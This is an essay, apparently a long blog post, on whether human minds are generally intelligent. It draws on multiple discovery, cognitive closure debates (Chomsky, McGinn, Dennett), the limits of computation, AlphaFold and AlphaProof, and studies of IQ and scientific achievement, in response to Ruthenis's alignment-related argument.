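If science belongs to cultures, individual scientists should be replaceable. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that they often are. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They suggested that such discoveries become almost inevitable once a culture contains the necessary elements.

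The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He thought that multiple discovery was the normal case, and that many discoveries have only one name attached because other people heard the news and stopped. With Elinor Barber, he examined 264 multiples in detail. The historian Derek de Solla Price then proposed a simple model in which 1,000 people each pick an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The apples are discoveries, and two hands on the same apple make a multiple:

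| People making the same discovery | Merton and Barber's count | Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The model fits well except in the last row, where some discoveries seem to have been unusually likely to be made. But it doesn't imply that discoveries are inevitable. About 368 of the apples are never picked, and about another 368 are each picked by exactly one person. If someone who picked an apple had stayed at home, the chance that nobody else would have picked it is (1 − 1/1,000)^999, or about 37%.

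A discovery that nobody makes this year can still be made next year, so in many cases the individual's contribution is to make it sooner. If Merton is right about people who stopped, duplication is also more common than the count shows. But some multiples are not really the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn (1959) examined a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two of them had said the same thing. Historians could see that their ideas belonged together only because they already knew the finished law.

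Merton still thought individuals mattered. He noted that other scientists independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but that it took about 30 people to do so.

The record of independent discoveries is good evidence that scientists need the right prior knowledge. Nobody in the Stone Age could have discovered natural selection, because they didn't have geology, animal breeding or Malthus's essay on population. But the record is weak evidence against general intelligence in individuals. Darwin and Wallace each had to see what the prior knowledge implied, and the fact that more than one person did so suggests that the required ability is less rare than if only one had.

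### What culture needs from individuals

Other animals have traditions. Some chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and others don't, and the young learn from their elders. Dean and colleagues say that no animal tradition has unambiguously become more complex over time. But the primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, thinks chimpanzees may have cumulative culture in an extremely rare form. Either way, chimpanzees have no science, so having a culture is not enough to produce it.

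Henrich can say that human culture is special because it accumulates, but why it accumulates still needs explaining. The proposed explanations, such as better copying, teaching, generosity and causal understanding, are all traits of individual people, though not all of them amount to general intelligence. Perfect copying, for example, could let a species preserve everything its ancestors knew without ever adding to it.

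Somebody has to make each addition to a culture's science. *Eureka!* quotes the comparison that innovation is to cultural evolution what mutation is to biological evolution. This helps defenders of the individual less than it seems to, because mutations require no intelligence. If scientific ideas arose as blindly as mutations, a culture could get all of its science by keeping the lucky ones. Some discoveries begin with luck, as when mould spoiled one of Alexander Fleming's cultures of bacteria and led him to penicillin. Still, he had to see that the mould mattered, and Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, had to lead the work of turning it into a drug. Maxwell's displacement current is harder to attribute to luck, because he could write down his reason for it.

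The ability to learn any of the sciences from others is itself a general ability in the comparative sense, even if the learner never discovers anything. A baby born to foragers and brought up in Lagos or Kyoto could become a chemist, a lawyer or a composer, because the same brain can learn any of these professions. A chemistry student also can't get by on imitation, since an examiner will set problems that nobody in the class has seen.

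This reply doesn't establish universality, because a person who could learn anything a culture had already worked out might still add to it only in small steps and by luck.

### Ruthenis's answer to the delay

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis supposes that the general algorithm has few resources and little influence at first, which would explain both the human delay and the one he expects in machines. He adds that a mind may also be unskilled at directing its own reasoning.

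Brains did not grow in the centuries before Galileo, so a shortage of mental resources can't explain why science came when it did. Skill in directing one's reasoning is a more promising explanation because people can learn it from each other. Luria's villagers may have lacked practice at this. But if the skill comes from schools, books and arguments with colleagues, Ruthenis's explanation of why science came late is largely the same as Henrich's and Heyes's.

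We would also expect a long delay if people mostly invent things by combining what they already have. Suppose that knowledge doubled every 15,000 years. After 300,000 years it would have doubled 20 times and grown about a millionfold, yet half of it would date from the last 15,000 years. The real history was much less regular, with losses as well as gains, but anything that grows in proportion to its size normally starts slowly.

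The long delay before humans developed science is strong evidence against the idea that a general mind will quickly produce science from nothing. It does little to show whether humans have general minds that needed a large stock of knowledge or narrower minds that relied on culture, because science would have come late in either case. To distinguish the two, one has to look at what individuals do with that knowledge once they have it. People easily learn very different sciences, which favours the view that their minds are general.

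### If the community is what is general

Some knowledge may not belong to any one person. In 2015 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. No single author could have checked all the magnets, detectors, software and statistics. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes cases like this, in which only the group as a whole has the knowledge.

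One could conclude that general intelligence belongs to a community that uses writing and instruments. The argument from science would still work, but "humans" in its premises would mean people collectively. An individual would need to be general enough to take part, which might mean learning one specialism and trusting colleagues about the others. The community could still be general if a physicist in it could never have learned immunology, as long as someone else could.

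Not every community would qualify. People in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Greece had writing for many centuries without developing experimental science as a regular institution, though some of them did superb astronomy and mathematics. A community can become more or less general without any change in its members' brains, because its range depends on its habits of criticism, its instruments and how freely its members share results. This is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is all or nothing, unless he means only individuals.

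On this view, an AI system trained on the accumulated writing of many people might also be more comparable to a research community than to a lone scientist.

A community can also overcome some limits that would stop any one of its members. It can detect radio waves, keep records of a thousand years of eclipses and complete a proof too long for one lifetime. But it has to divide a problem into parts that people can understand, and somebody has to see how the parts fit. The explanation with a million parts, which was a problem for Deutsch's account, may be a problem for this one too. A million specialists could each understand and vouch for one part, and the community could use the whole explanation to make correct predictions without anyone understanding it.

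## Whether the absence of known limits is evidence

Nobody has yet shown that some part of the world is permanently beyond what people can model, alone or together. Ruthenis counts this in favour of universality, but it is good evidence only if people who looked for such a limit would probably have found it had it existed.

The physicist Arthur Eddington told a story about a man who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide. After many catches, he concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. More fishing with that net will never correct him, because smaller creatures always escape. A human mind could be like that net. If there are things it cannot conceive of, they will be missing from its list of unsolved problems, but the list will still look complete. Deutsch rejects Martin Rees's doubts about human understanding, but Rees suggests in Scientific American's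 *Is Science Infinite* that we may not even be aware of the concepts we lack.

This is the selection problem. Nobody will find a limit on human minds if there is none, or if there is one that can't be detected from inside. The absence of known limits is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the absence is not evidence for either. It is evidence that there is no limit only to the extent that we would have found a real one by now.

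### The traces a limit would leave

Ruthenis thinks that if humans could form only certain kinds of concept, we would see signs of it. He would expect other animals to keep succeeding by methods we could never make sense of. We might see an octopus benefit from a series of actions and be fundamentally unable to work out why. He would also expect nature to be full of orderly processes that nobody could begin to model. In fact, he says, we can always find out what evidence an animal is using and how its plan works.

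Desert ants are a good example for him. An ant that has wandered in search of food can walk straight home across bare ground. To do this, it has to keep a running total of its movements. If it has gone 6 metres east and 8 metres north, for instance, home is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres to the south-west. No human could do this reliably over a long, winding route without instruments, but we have the concepts needed to understand the ability, and biologists have worked out how the ants do it. In 2006 Martin Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just reached some food. These ants walked too far on the way home, and ants with shortened legs stopped too soon, as one would expect if ants measure distance by something like counting steps.

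We could identify an animal, such as an octopus, as beyond our understanding only if it had a faculty based on principles we can't conceive of and the results of that faculty were conspicuous. Biologists would also have to tell a permanent failure to explain it from a puzzle they had not solved yet.

The first condition is unlikely to hold even if humans have serious limits. Animals evolved to find food, mates and shelter in the same world as us, mostly with smaller brains. One of Ruthenis's commenters said that we could be smarter than octopuses without having reached any ceiling of intelligence. Ruthenis answered that if general intelligence did not exist, no animal would be smarter than another. Each would have only algorithms for particular tasks, and it would be odd that we can model all of them. But this answer leaves out the possibility of a mind that is broader than any other animal's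 and still limited. Such a mind would also understand octopuses, so our success in modelling animals is hardly evidence that our own minds aren't limited in this way.

A permanent failure to understand something is also hard to recognise. Another commenter pointed out that the universe started off incomprehensible to us. Lightning, disease and the motions of the planets baffled people for most of history, until language and accumulated knowledge allowed them to make progress, so being baffled for a long time is weak evidence of a limit. But if we classify everything baffling as "not yet explained", no observation could count as finding a limit, and our not having found one isn't evidence that none exists. Ruthenis therefore needs to say what a failure would look like.

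Nature as a whole is better evidence than animals are. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all fields of study depend on some concept that humans can't form, and that people have investigated 20 fields thoroughly and made sense of them all. If the fields are independent, the probability of this is:

P(success in all 20) = (1 − *f*)^20

| Fields that need an impossible concept | Chance of success in all 20 | Likelihood ratio in favour of no limits |
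|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 8 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about a million |

These numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the support for Ruthenis's argument, because scientists tend to choose problems on which they expect to make progress. Still, they show that our record is very strong evidence that we are not blind to half of what we study. Universality requires that we be blind to no field, and the record barely counts against the hypothesis that we are blind to one in a hundred.

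### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks it would be astonishing if human minds had no limits. He calls the questions they are equipped to solve "problems" and the rest "mysteries". He uses the term "science-forming faculty" for whatever mental capacities people use in scientific inquiry, and he expects it to have a definite range, like any other part of the body.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) says that human understanding has limits, which he considers a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Rats cannot learn a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long they train, because they don't have the concept. Some other creature might find our mysteries as simple as we find that maze. Chomsky thinks we should be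 grateful for our limits, because a mind without the built-in structure that imposes them would have no abilities.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion without relying on biology. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes him as holding that every finite cognitive system has a structure that restricts what it can represent. In his view, there are bound to be thoughts we are "unequipped to think", and the idea of a mind without such bounds is incoherent. His argument applies to any possible mind, including ones that didn't evolve.

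Chomsky and Fodor are surely right that minds have a fixed structure, but that doesn't necessarily prevent them from grasping any truth about the world. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine with a digital computer. Both have fixed wiring, but the adding machine can only add, while the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. They suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and humans like the computer.

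Chomsky argues, against optimists like Deutsch, that an infinite range can still have limits. English contains infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones, and the infinite set of whole numbers leaves out most of the real numbers. So science could go on producing better explanations forever without reaching some particular truth. This is a good answer to anyone who infers universality from endless progress. But the example of numbers can also support the optimists, because mathematicians who began with whole numbers were able to build the real numbers out of them. A fraction is a pair of whole numbers, and Richard Dedekind defined the square root of 2 by the way it divides the positive fractions into those whose square is less than 2 and those whose square is more.

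Fodor doubted that minds can extend themselves like this because he believed that all our basic concepts are innate. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, mocks the implication that Aristotle had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it. If Fodor is right, our stock of concepts is fixed at birth and a limit is quite likely. But his argument for a limit is much weaker if people can acquire more powerful concepts than they started with, as Carey's account of how children learn to count implies.

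### McGinn's candidate

Chomsky and Fodor argue that there must be mysteries somewhere. The philosopher Colin McGinn claims to have found one, the link between the brain and consciousness. He argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds are cognitively closed to whatever explains this link. In his view, the explanation would involve nothing supernatural, and another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

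McGinn thinks that a mind can notice signs of its own limits. He imagines a mind that can form only ideas copied from its perceptions. It could never conceive of atoms, but it could notice the events that atoms explain, such as water boiling or iron rusting, and they would permanently puzzle it. This is close to Ruthenis's claim that limits leave traces, but McGinn thinks we have already found such a trace in our bafflement about consciousness. He admits that centuries of failure to explain consciousness are only suggestive, so he adds an argument.

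He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, makes it conscious. We can't discover P by introspection, because introspection shows us our experiences and not how they depend on the brain. We can't perceive P either, since our senses present things laid out in space, and he thinks no spatial arrangement of parts could explain why a brain is conscious. The remaining option is to infer P, but we form concepts of unobserved things by extending what we observe, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. Physical concepts of this sort are enough to explain what we observe in the brain, so we will never have a reason to introduce P. He thinks a general increase in intelligence wouldn't help if our descendants still formed their concepts in the same ways.

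Fodor reviewed McGinn's book in the *London Review of Books* ("Too hard for our kind of mind") and agreed about part of the difficulty. He thought computers had given us real insight into how a physical process could be rational, but that the better we understand this, the less we see what rationality has to do with consciousness.

McGinn's argument is weakest in its step about inference. Maxwell began by extending what he knew about fluids and gears, but his final laws did not describe any arrangement of them. So scientists can start with familiar concepts and end up with quite different ones. McGinn could answer that the electromagnetic field is still spread out in space, and that P would require a much greater leap. Perhaps it would, but he has not shown that such leaps have a maximum size.

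### Understanding a question but not its answer

Dennett found McGinn's thesis "embarrassing". He accepted that some things might be beyond us in principle, but complained that McGinn had declared consciousness one of them without examining the concepts cognitive scientists were developing. He was also unimpressed by comparisons with animals. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Since we do understand questions about consciousness, Dennett wanted McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands some question and definitely can't understand the answer.

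In the same review, Dennett also argued from language. Chomsky and Fodor believe that people can in principle understand every grammatical sentence of their language, so Dennett asked why we couldn't understand the sentences that best explain consciousness. In 1996 he wrote that one of all the possible books of short English sentences is the best explanation of consciousness in under 500 pages, and that we could understand every sentence in it. Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003. He argued that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers, so if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution.

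Kriegel's claim seems right for questions that state their possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. A ten-year-old can understand the question of whether two cubes of positive whole numbers can add up to a third, and can understand either answer. The claim is much less plausible for questions that ask how or why. The same child can ask why it is impossible without being able to follow any proof. The child may be able to follow one later, so this isn't the permanent case Dennett asked for, but it shows that a question can be far easier to understand than its answer. Similarly, a reader of the 500-page book might understand every sentence and still fail to see how they fit together.

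Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the comparison with animals in another way, arguing that it takes very little to understand a question about something. A person who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" understands that question but may know nothing else about space-time. Demircioglu also argues that animals lack access to some properties for reasons unrelated to whether they can understand questions. If that is so, our ability to ask questions doesn't rule out the same sort of closure in us.

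This makes limits possible without making them likely. It also complicates the selection problem, because some limits would prevent us from ever answering a question we can ask, while others would prevent us from thinking of the question. Ruthenis's traces could reveal only limits that affect something we notice.

### What we cannot imagine and what we cannot represent

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". Understanding part of the world means having an accurate theory of it, while understanding a theory means grasping it intuitively. People can do either without the other. Medieval astronomers intuitively grasped the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth, but it was false. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory in which a particle can be in a superposition of two places, but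 nobody finds that easy to picture.

The tesseract, a cube in four dimensions, is a simpler example. Nobody can visualise one, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Moving a square at right angles to itself traces out a cube. Moving a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, traces out a tesseract:

Corners: 8 at the start + 8 at the end = 16

Edges: 12 at the start + 12 at the end + 8 traced by the moving corners = 32

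Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's evidence consists of bewilderment. He reports that the head spins and that no explanation seems adequate. That would show at most that we could never intuitively grasp the true theory of consciousness, though we might still discover it. This is a fair objection to much of what McGinn says, but it doesn't apply to his argument about inference, which concerns whether we could ever form the concept of P. If that argument works, we could not write the theory down.

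On Chomsky's account, physicists met a limit in the seventeenth century and got past it by lowering their aims. They had wanted a world they could understand the way a craftsman understands a machine, but Newton's theory of gravity had bodies acting on each other across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. After Newton, scientists gradually settled for theories they could understand, and stopped minding that the world those theories described was inconceivable. Whether that counts as a limit depends on what "model" means in Ruthenis's premise. Ruthenis asks for enough understanding to plan with, and engineers who launch satellites have that.

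Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues note that people once found it bizarre that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill. Students of quantum mechanics begin with analogies to planets and waves, learn where these fail, and have to calculate even trivial results. Experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before calculating it. A metaphor can also build on an earlier one. Newton explained the solar system, once a strange idea, by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system.

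Boudry and colleagues also think that discussions of a single unaided brain miss the point, because people use instruments, writing, mathematics, computers and each other. Dennett similarly thought that we could not grasp long division without pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who visited 40,000 years ago and saw that humans had evolved among slow objects in weak gravity. The visitors might have wrongly concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. The same conclusion about chimpanzees would have been right, so the example shows that a species' origins are a poor guide to what it can or cannot understand.

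Since nobody knows what tools people will invent, Boudry and colleagues say that McGinn must show that no possible combination of them would help. That is a fair demand of someone who says we will never understand consciousness. But a believer in universality must show something equally hard, that some combination of tools will always be enough.

Boudry and colleagues allow that inquiry might slow down. They think this would be more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall, because each step would take more effort but none would be impossible. This weakens Ruthenis's premise in a way they don't mention. People would notice if they hit a wall, but if inquiry just got harder, scientists could always say they had not reached a limit and only needed more money and time, even if they had learned nothing important for a century.

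### Five things people call limits

Part of the trouble is that writers use "limit" for very different obstacles. At least five are worth separating.

Limits need not be invisible, since people have discovered at least one from inside, by proof. Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H outputs, stopping if H outputs "runs for ever" and running for ever if H outputs "stops". H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

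Some computations would take too long. Chess has a perfect strategy, but there are more than 10^44 possible positions. Without a shortcut, a computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 3 × 10^18 years, over 200 million times the age of the universe.

Some data are out of reach for any observer in our position, however intelligent. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of regions beyond the edge of the visible universe. They say something similar about truly random processes. Even a perfect mind could not predict with certainty when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

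Some theories, like quantum mechanics, make accurate predictions but defy intuition. There may also be concepts we could not form at all. McGinn's P is the best-known candidate, but there is no agreed example, and the selection problem makes it hard to see how there could be one.

| Obstacle | Example | Could a better mind in our position overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| No computable answer | Whether any given program stops | Not if it works by computation |
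| Computation too long | Perfect chess | Only with a shortcut or vastly more computing power |
| Missing data | Regions beyond the visible universe | No |
| Defies intuition | Superposition | Perhaps, but we can use the theory already |
| Concept we can't form | P, if McGinn is right | Yes |

Only the last of these would directly refute the claim that humans can model anything that can be modelled. Uncomputable questions and missing data would stop any mind in our position, so they aren't evidence of a limit specific to ours. Long computations matter when a shortcut exists, because finding shortcuts is a large part of intelligence, but running out of time doesn't in itself make a mind narrow. A theory that defies intuition is some evidence for generality, because people have reasoned successfully where their evolved expectations fail.

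None of the five would refute the weaker claim that humans can learn far more kinds of things than other animals can, because a creature could be unable to grasp P and still have invented chemistry, law and the novel.

### Prediction without understanding

If there are concepts we can't form, machines might reach the answers before we do. Biologists already rely on AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, although nobody can state the rule it uses.

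A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up. Chemists know a great deal about how its atoms attract and repel each other, but its shape is hard to predict because it could fold in so many ways. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. AlphaFold avoids searching through them by using patterns it learned from known structures. People understand some of what it relies on. When two links touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so links that vary together across related species are probably close to each other. Biologists knew this before AlphaFold was built, and its designers gave it sets of related sequences so that it could use the pattern.

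AlphaFold therefore looks more like a shortcut through a long computation than a concept beyond human reach. Riegler (1998) would probably have called it an extension of science. In *The end of science*, he treated science as a way of organising experience to make predictions, and thought computers could carry out "externalized deductions" free of the limits on human reasoning. Anyone who thinks science aims at explanation will be less satisfied, because a program that only predicts a protein's shape, like Deutsch's oracle, doesn't explain why the protein has that shape.

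The distinction between representing and imagining leaves some cases unclear. Vlerick and Boudry say that representing something means translating its properties into an "intelligible medium". The equations of quantum mechanics meet this condition because physicists can read them, rearrange them and derive new results, but the millions of numbers inside a neural network mostly don't. If such a network contained the only accurate theory of a phenomenon, it would be odd to say that humans had represented the phenomenon, but also odd to say that they had no access to it, since they built the network and can query it however they like.

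A better test is whether people can learn the concepts a machine uses. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the chess program AlphaZero used but that were missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the result suggests that people had missed at least some of the ideas that are new to them, rather than being unable to form them.

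Mathematical proofs raise the same question. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is beyond us only because of its length, since each step is elementary and people can understand the program that checks the steps.

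AI systems can now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, solved the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, and mathematicians could follow the solution. A future proof might be too unintuitive or too long for us to follow, but it could not contain a concept that we are unable to express. Every definition in a formal proof is built from earlier ones, down to a few basic rules that people wrote, so a reader could always look up what a new term means, even if they never saw why anyone would want to define it.

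Scientific models that nobody has written out in such a language are more likely to reveal a limit of that sort. Ruthenis said he would expect limited minds to see other creatures succeed by methods those minds could never explain. Octopuses were unlikely to provide a case, but a machine trained on more data than any person could study might. One unexplained network would not be enough to show a limit, since researchers may not have worked on it long enough. There would be much stronger evidence against Ruthenis's view if several independently built systems could explain a theory to one another and use it to make new predictions, while people with every available tool kept failing to learn it from them.

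## What the rarity of scientific genius shows

Hardly anyone has invented an important scientific concept. Millions of people understand the electromagnetic field well enough to use it, but they all learned it from a tradition that began with Faraday and Maxwell. A critic can therefore accept that Maxwell had general intelligence and question whether his work is evidence that other people have it.

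Ruthenis needs an answer because, when a commenter asked whether any humans had general intelligence, he replied, "Yes, ~all of them." Yet he relied on the rarity of genius himself when he argued against tests such as training an AI only on what people knew in 1940 and asking it to make the great discoveries of the next 80 years. He wrote, "Not all generally-intelligent entities are scientific geniuses," and pointed out that most humans would fail this test too.

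These two positions are consistent. If a machine can be general without making a great discovery, so can a person. A critic who takes most people's lack of discoveries as evidence that they aren't general should also accept the 80-year test as fair to machines. But their consistency is not evidence that ordinary people are general. For that, Ruthenis needs either a reason to think that geniuses have the same kind of mind as everyone else, or some achievement that is much more common than a great discovery.

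### Why success counts for more than failure

Suppose that a general mind has a 0.001 chance of making a great scientific discovery, and that a mind without general intelligence has a 0.00001 chance. An easier test would be to learn an unfamiliar field from a textbook. Suppose a general mind passes that with probability 0.9 and a non-general one with probability 0.1. All four numbers are invented, but they show how differently the two tests behave:

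| Test | Likelihood ratio if the mind succeeds | Likelihood ratio if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Great discovery | 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100 | 0.999 / 0.99999 = about 0.999 |
| Textbook | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 = about 0.11 |

Someone who is 50% confident that a mind is general should become 99% confident after seeing it make a great discovery. If it makes no discovery, their confidence should fall only to 49.98%. If it takes the textbook test instead, their confidence should rise to 90% if it passes and fall to 10% if it fails. About 2,200 independent failures to make a great discovery would lower their confidence as much as one failure on the textbook test.

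The hard test also rarely produces a success to learn from. An undecided tester has about 1 chance in 2,000 of seeing one, and other people may then deny that it was a discovery. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, accepts that discoveries by an AI would be evidence of real intelligence but expects experts to struggle to agree on what counts as one. Examiners can mark a textbook test much more easily.

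The ratio of 100 applies when a single mind makes a discovery, not when some member of a whole species does. With the same invented numbers, 10 million researchers without general intelligence would make about 100 great discoveries, so the fact that humans have made some is almost as probable without general intelligence as with it. The number of discoveries is more informative, because 10 million researchers with general intelligence would make about 10,000. The difficulty of the discoveries also matters. If no number of narrow minds could have arrived at the electromagnetic field, Maxwell alone is enough to show that at least some humans have general intelligence. Similarly, a machine's discovery is weaker evidence if its developers let it make a million attempts and published only the best.

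### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each author had in an index of chemistry, and how many contributions each physicist had in a history of physics. In both lists, nearly 60% of the people appeared only once. The rest roughly followed a rule:

authors with *n* papers = authors with one paper / *n*²

If 1,000 chemists have written one paper each, the rule predicts these numbers:

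| Papers | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 111 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 |

Under Lotka's law, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 6% of authors write ten or more, and they produce 45% of all papers. Lotka's lists also leave out everyone who never published, which is most people.

Such inequality can arise even if the most productive scientists have no ability that the others lack. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, showed this in a 1957 study of publication rates in research laboratories. He suggested that writing a paper depends on about eight things, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and responding well to criticism. If their effects multiply, a scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

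Shockley's model is only one possible explanation. Early success also brings jobs, money and good students, which lead to more success, so two equally able scientists could end up publishing very different numbers of papers. In either explanation, the gap in output is much larger than any difference between the scientists' minds. Lotka's law is therefore weak evidence that great scientists have a different kind of mind.

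### The children Terman chose

In the early 1920s the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman looked for the most intelligent schoolchildren in California and chose about 1,500, mostly with an IQ of at least 135, to follow through life. He tested Shockley and turned him down, and he also turned down Luis Alvarez, then about ten. According to the magazine Nautilus, Alvarez had a doctorate by the age of 25 and became one of the century's great experimental physicists, winning the Nobel Prize in 1968.

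Many of the children Terman did choose had distinguished careers, but The SAGE Encyclopedia of Educational Research, Measurement, and Evaluation (2018) notes that none of them won a Nobel Prize and that the study produced no "indisputable geniuses". The absence of laureates is very weak evidence that IQ has little to do with great science, although people often cite it for that purpose. Suppose that one child in a million grows up to win a Nobel Prize in science, and that all of these children score in the top 1% on IQ tests. A child in the top 1% then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, so a sample of 1,500 should contain 0.15 laureates on average. Terman would have found none 86% of the time, even though every laureate in this example has a very high IQ.

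*Genius Revisited Revisited* makes the same point about Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for children with high IQs. Its former pupils did well in education and income, but none became famous for a great achievement. The essay adds that the school tested its pupils when they were very young. Some children who score exceptionally well at that age do so partly by luck, and they tend to score closer to the average later.

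The two rejections are harder to dismiss, but a child who misses a cutoff of 135 can still be far above average, and a single test is not very precise. The rejections are good evidence that a childhood IQ score is a poor way to identify individual future geniuses, but they don't show that someone of average ability is likely to win a Nobel Prize.

Terman later compared the most and least successful men in his sample. Their childhood IQs hardly differed, as Nautilus reports. The successful men had shown more persistence and confidence, and more of them came from educated families.

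### Differences within the top 1%

A larger project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, began in 1971 and avoided one of Terman's difficulties. Very able children get nearly everything right on ordinary tests, so those tests can't separate them. The researchers instead gave 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for people of about 17. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes what happened to more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% over the next 25 years. Those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, obtain patents and publish research. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population, in which under 2% earn a doctorate and about 1% obtain a patent.

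RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells an IQ test, gives the figures as 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents and between 4.5 and 5 for publications. It describes the top quarter as that many "times more likely" to succeed than the bottom quarter, but the figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. If 20% of the bottom quarter had doctorates, for example, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter did, which is 2.4 times as many.

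*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scores help mainly by getting people into graduate school. Using data on 1,586 participants, it compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. Among those with doctorates, the ones who had scored higher in maths at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, and the same was true among those with only a bachelor's or a master's degree. Only 18 participants later gained tenure-track posts in maths or science at leading American universities, and their maths scores at 13 averaged 697 out of 800, according to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007). The lowest was 580, still above the scores of most of the older students who take the test.

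Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops helping. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, also find little support for a threshold in a wider range of studies.

The chance of success seems to rise gradually with ability. If great scientists had a faculty that other people lacked, we might expect a jump somewhere, with almost no achievement below it, but nobody has found one. The evidence is limited, though, because these studies count patents and papers, and very few of those contain a new concept. A jump that affected only scientists like Maxwell would not show up in a sample of 2,300.

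The study also shows how often exceptionally able people don't do science at all. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) followed 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning through a programme at Duke University, and compared them with 320 similar people from the older study:

| | Older study | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
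| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

Most of these people had never published a peer-reviewed paper. Many had become lawyers, doctors or executives, and one was a professional poker player. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that they lack general intelligence, so it would be strange to conclude it about a bus driver because he hasn't published a paper either.

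### Training, opportunity and luck

Ability only partly explains who makes discoveries. Wai and Brown cite a pooled analysis in which cognitive test scores had a correlation of 0.19 with creative achievement in science. Squaring this shows that the scores account for under 4% of the variation in achievement between people. The true figure is probably higher, since most of the studies relied on self-reported achievements and many covered only a narrow range of ability, but that still leaves much of the variation to other causes.

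Scientific achievement depends partly on having the chance to try. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patents to tax records and found that children with parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children with parents below the median. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap. Makel and colleagues studied some of the ablest people ever tested, and they also qualify their conclusions about accomplishment with "if opportunity presents itself".

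Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras when he sent some of his theorems to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge in 1913. Hardy saw how good they were and brought him to England. Other mathematicians Ramanujan had written to had not helped him. If Hardy had also put the letter aside, few people would now know Ramanujan's name, even though his mind would have been the same.

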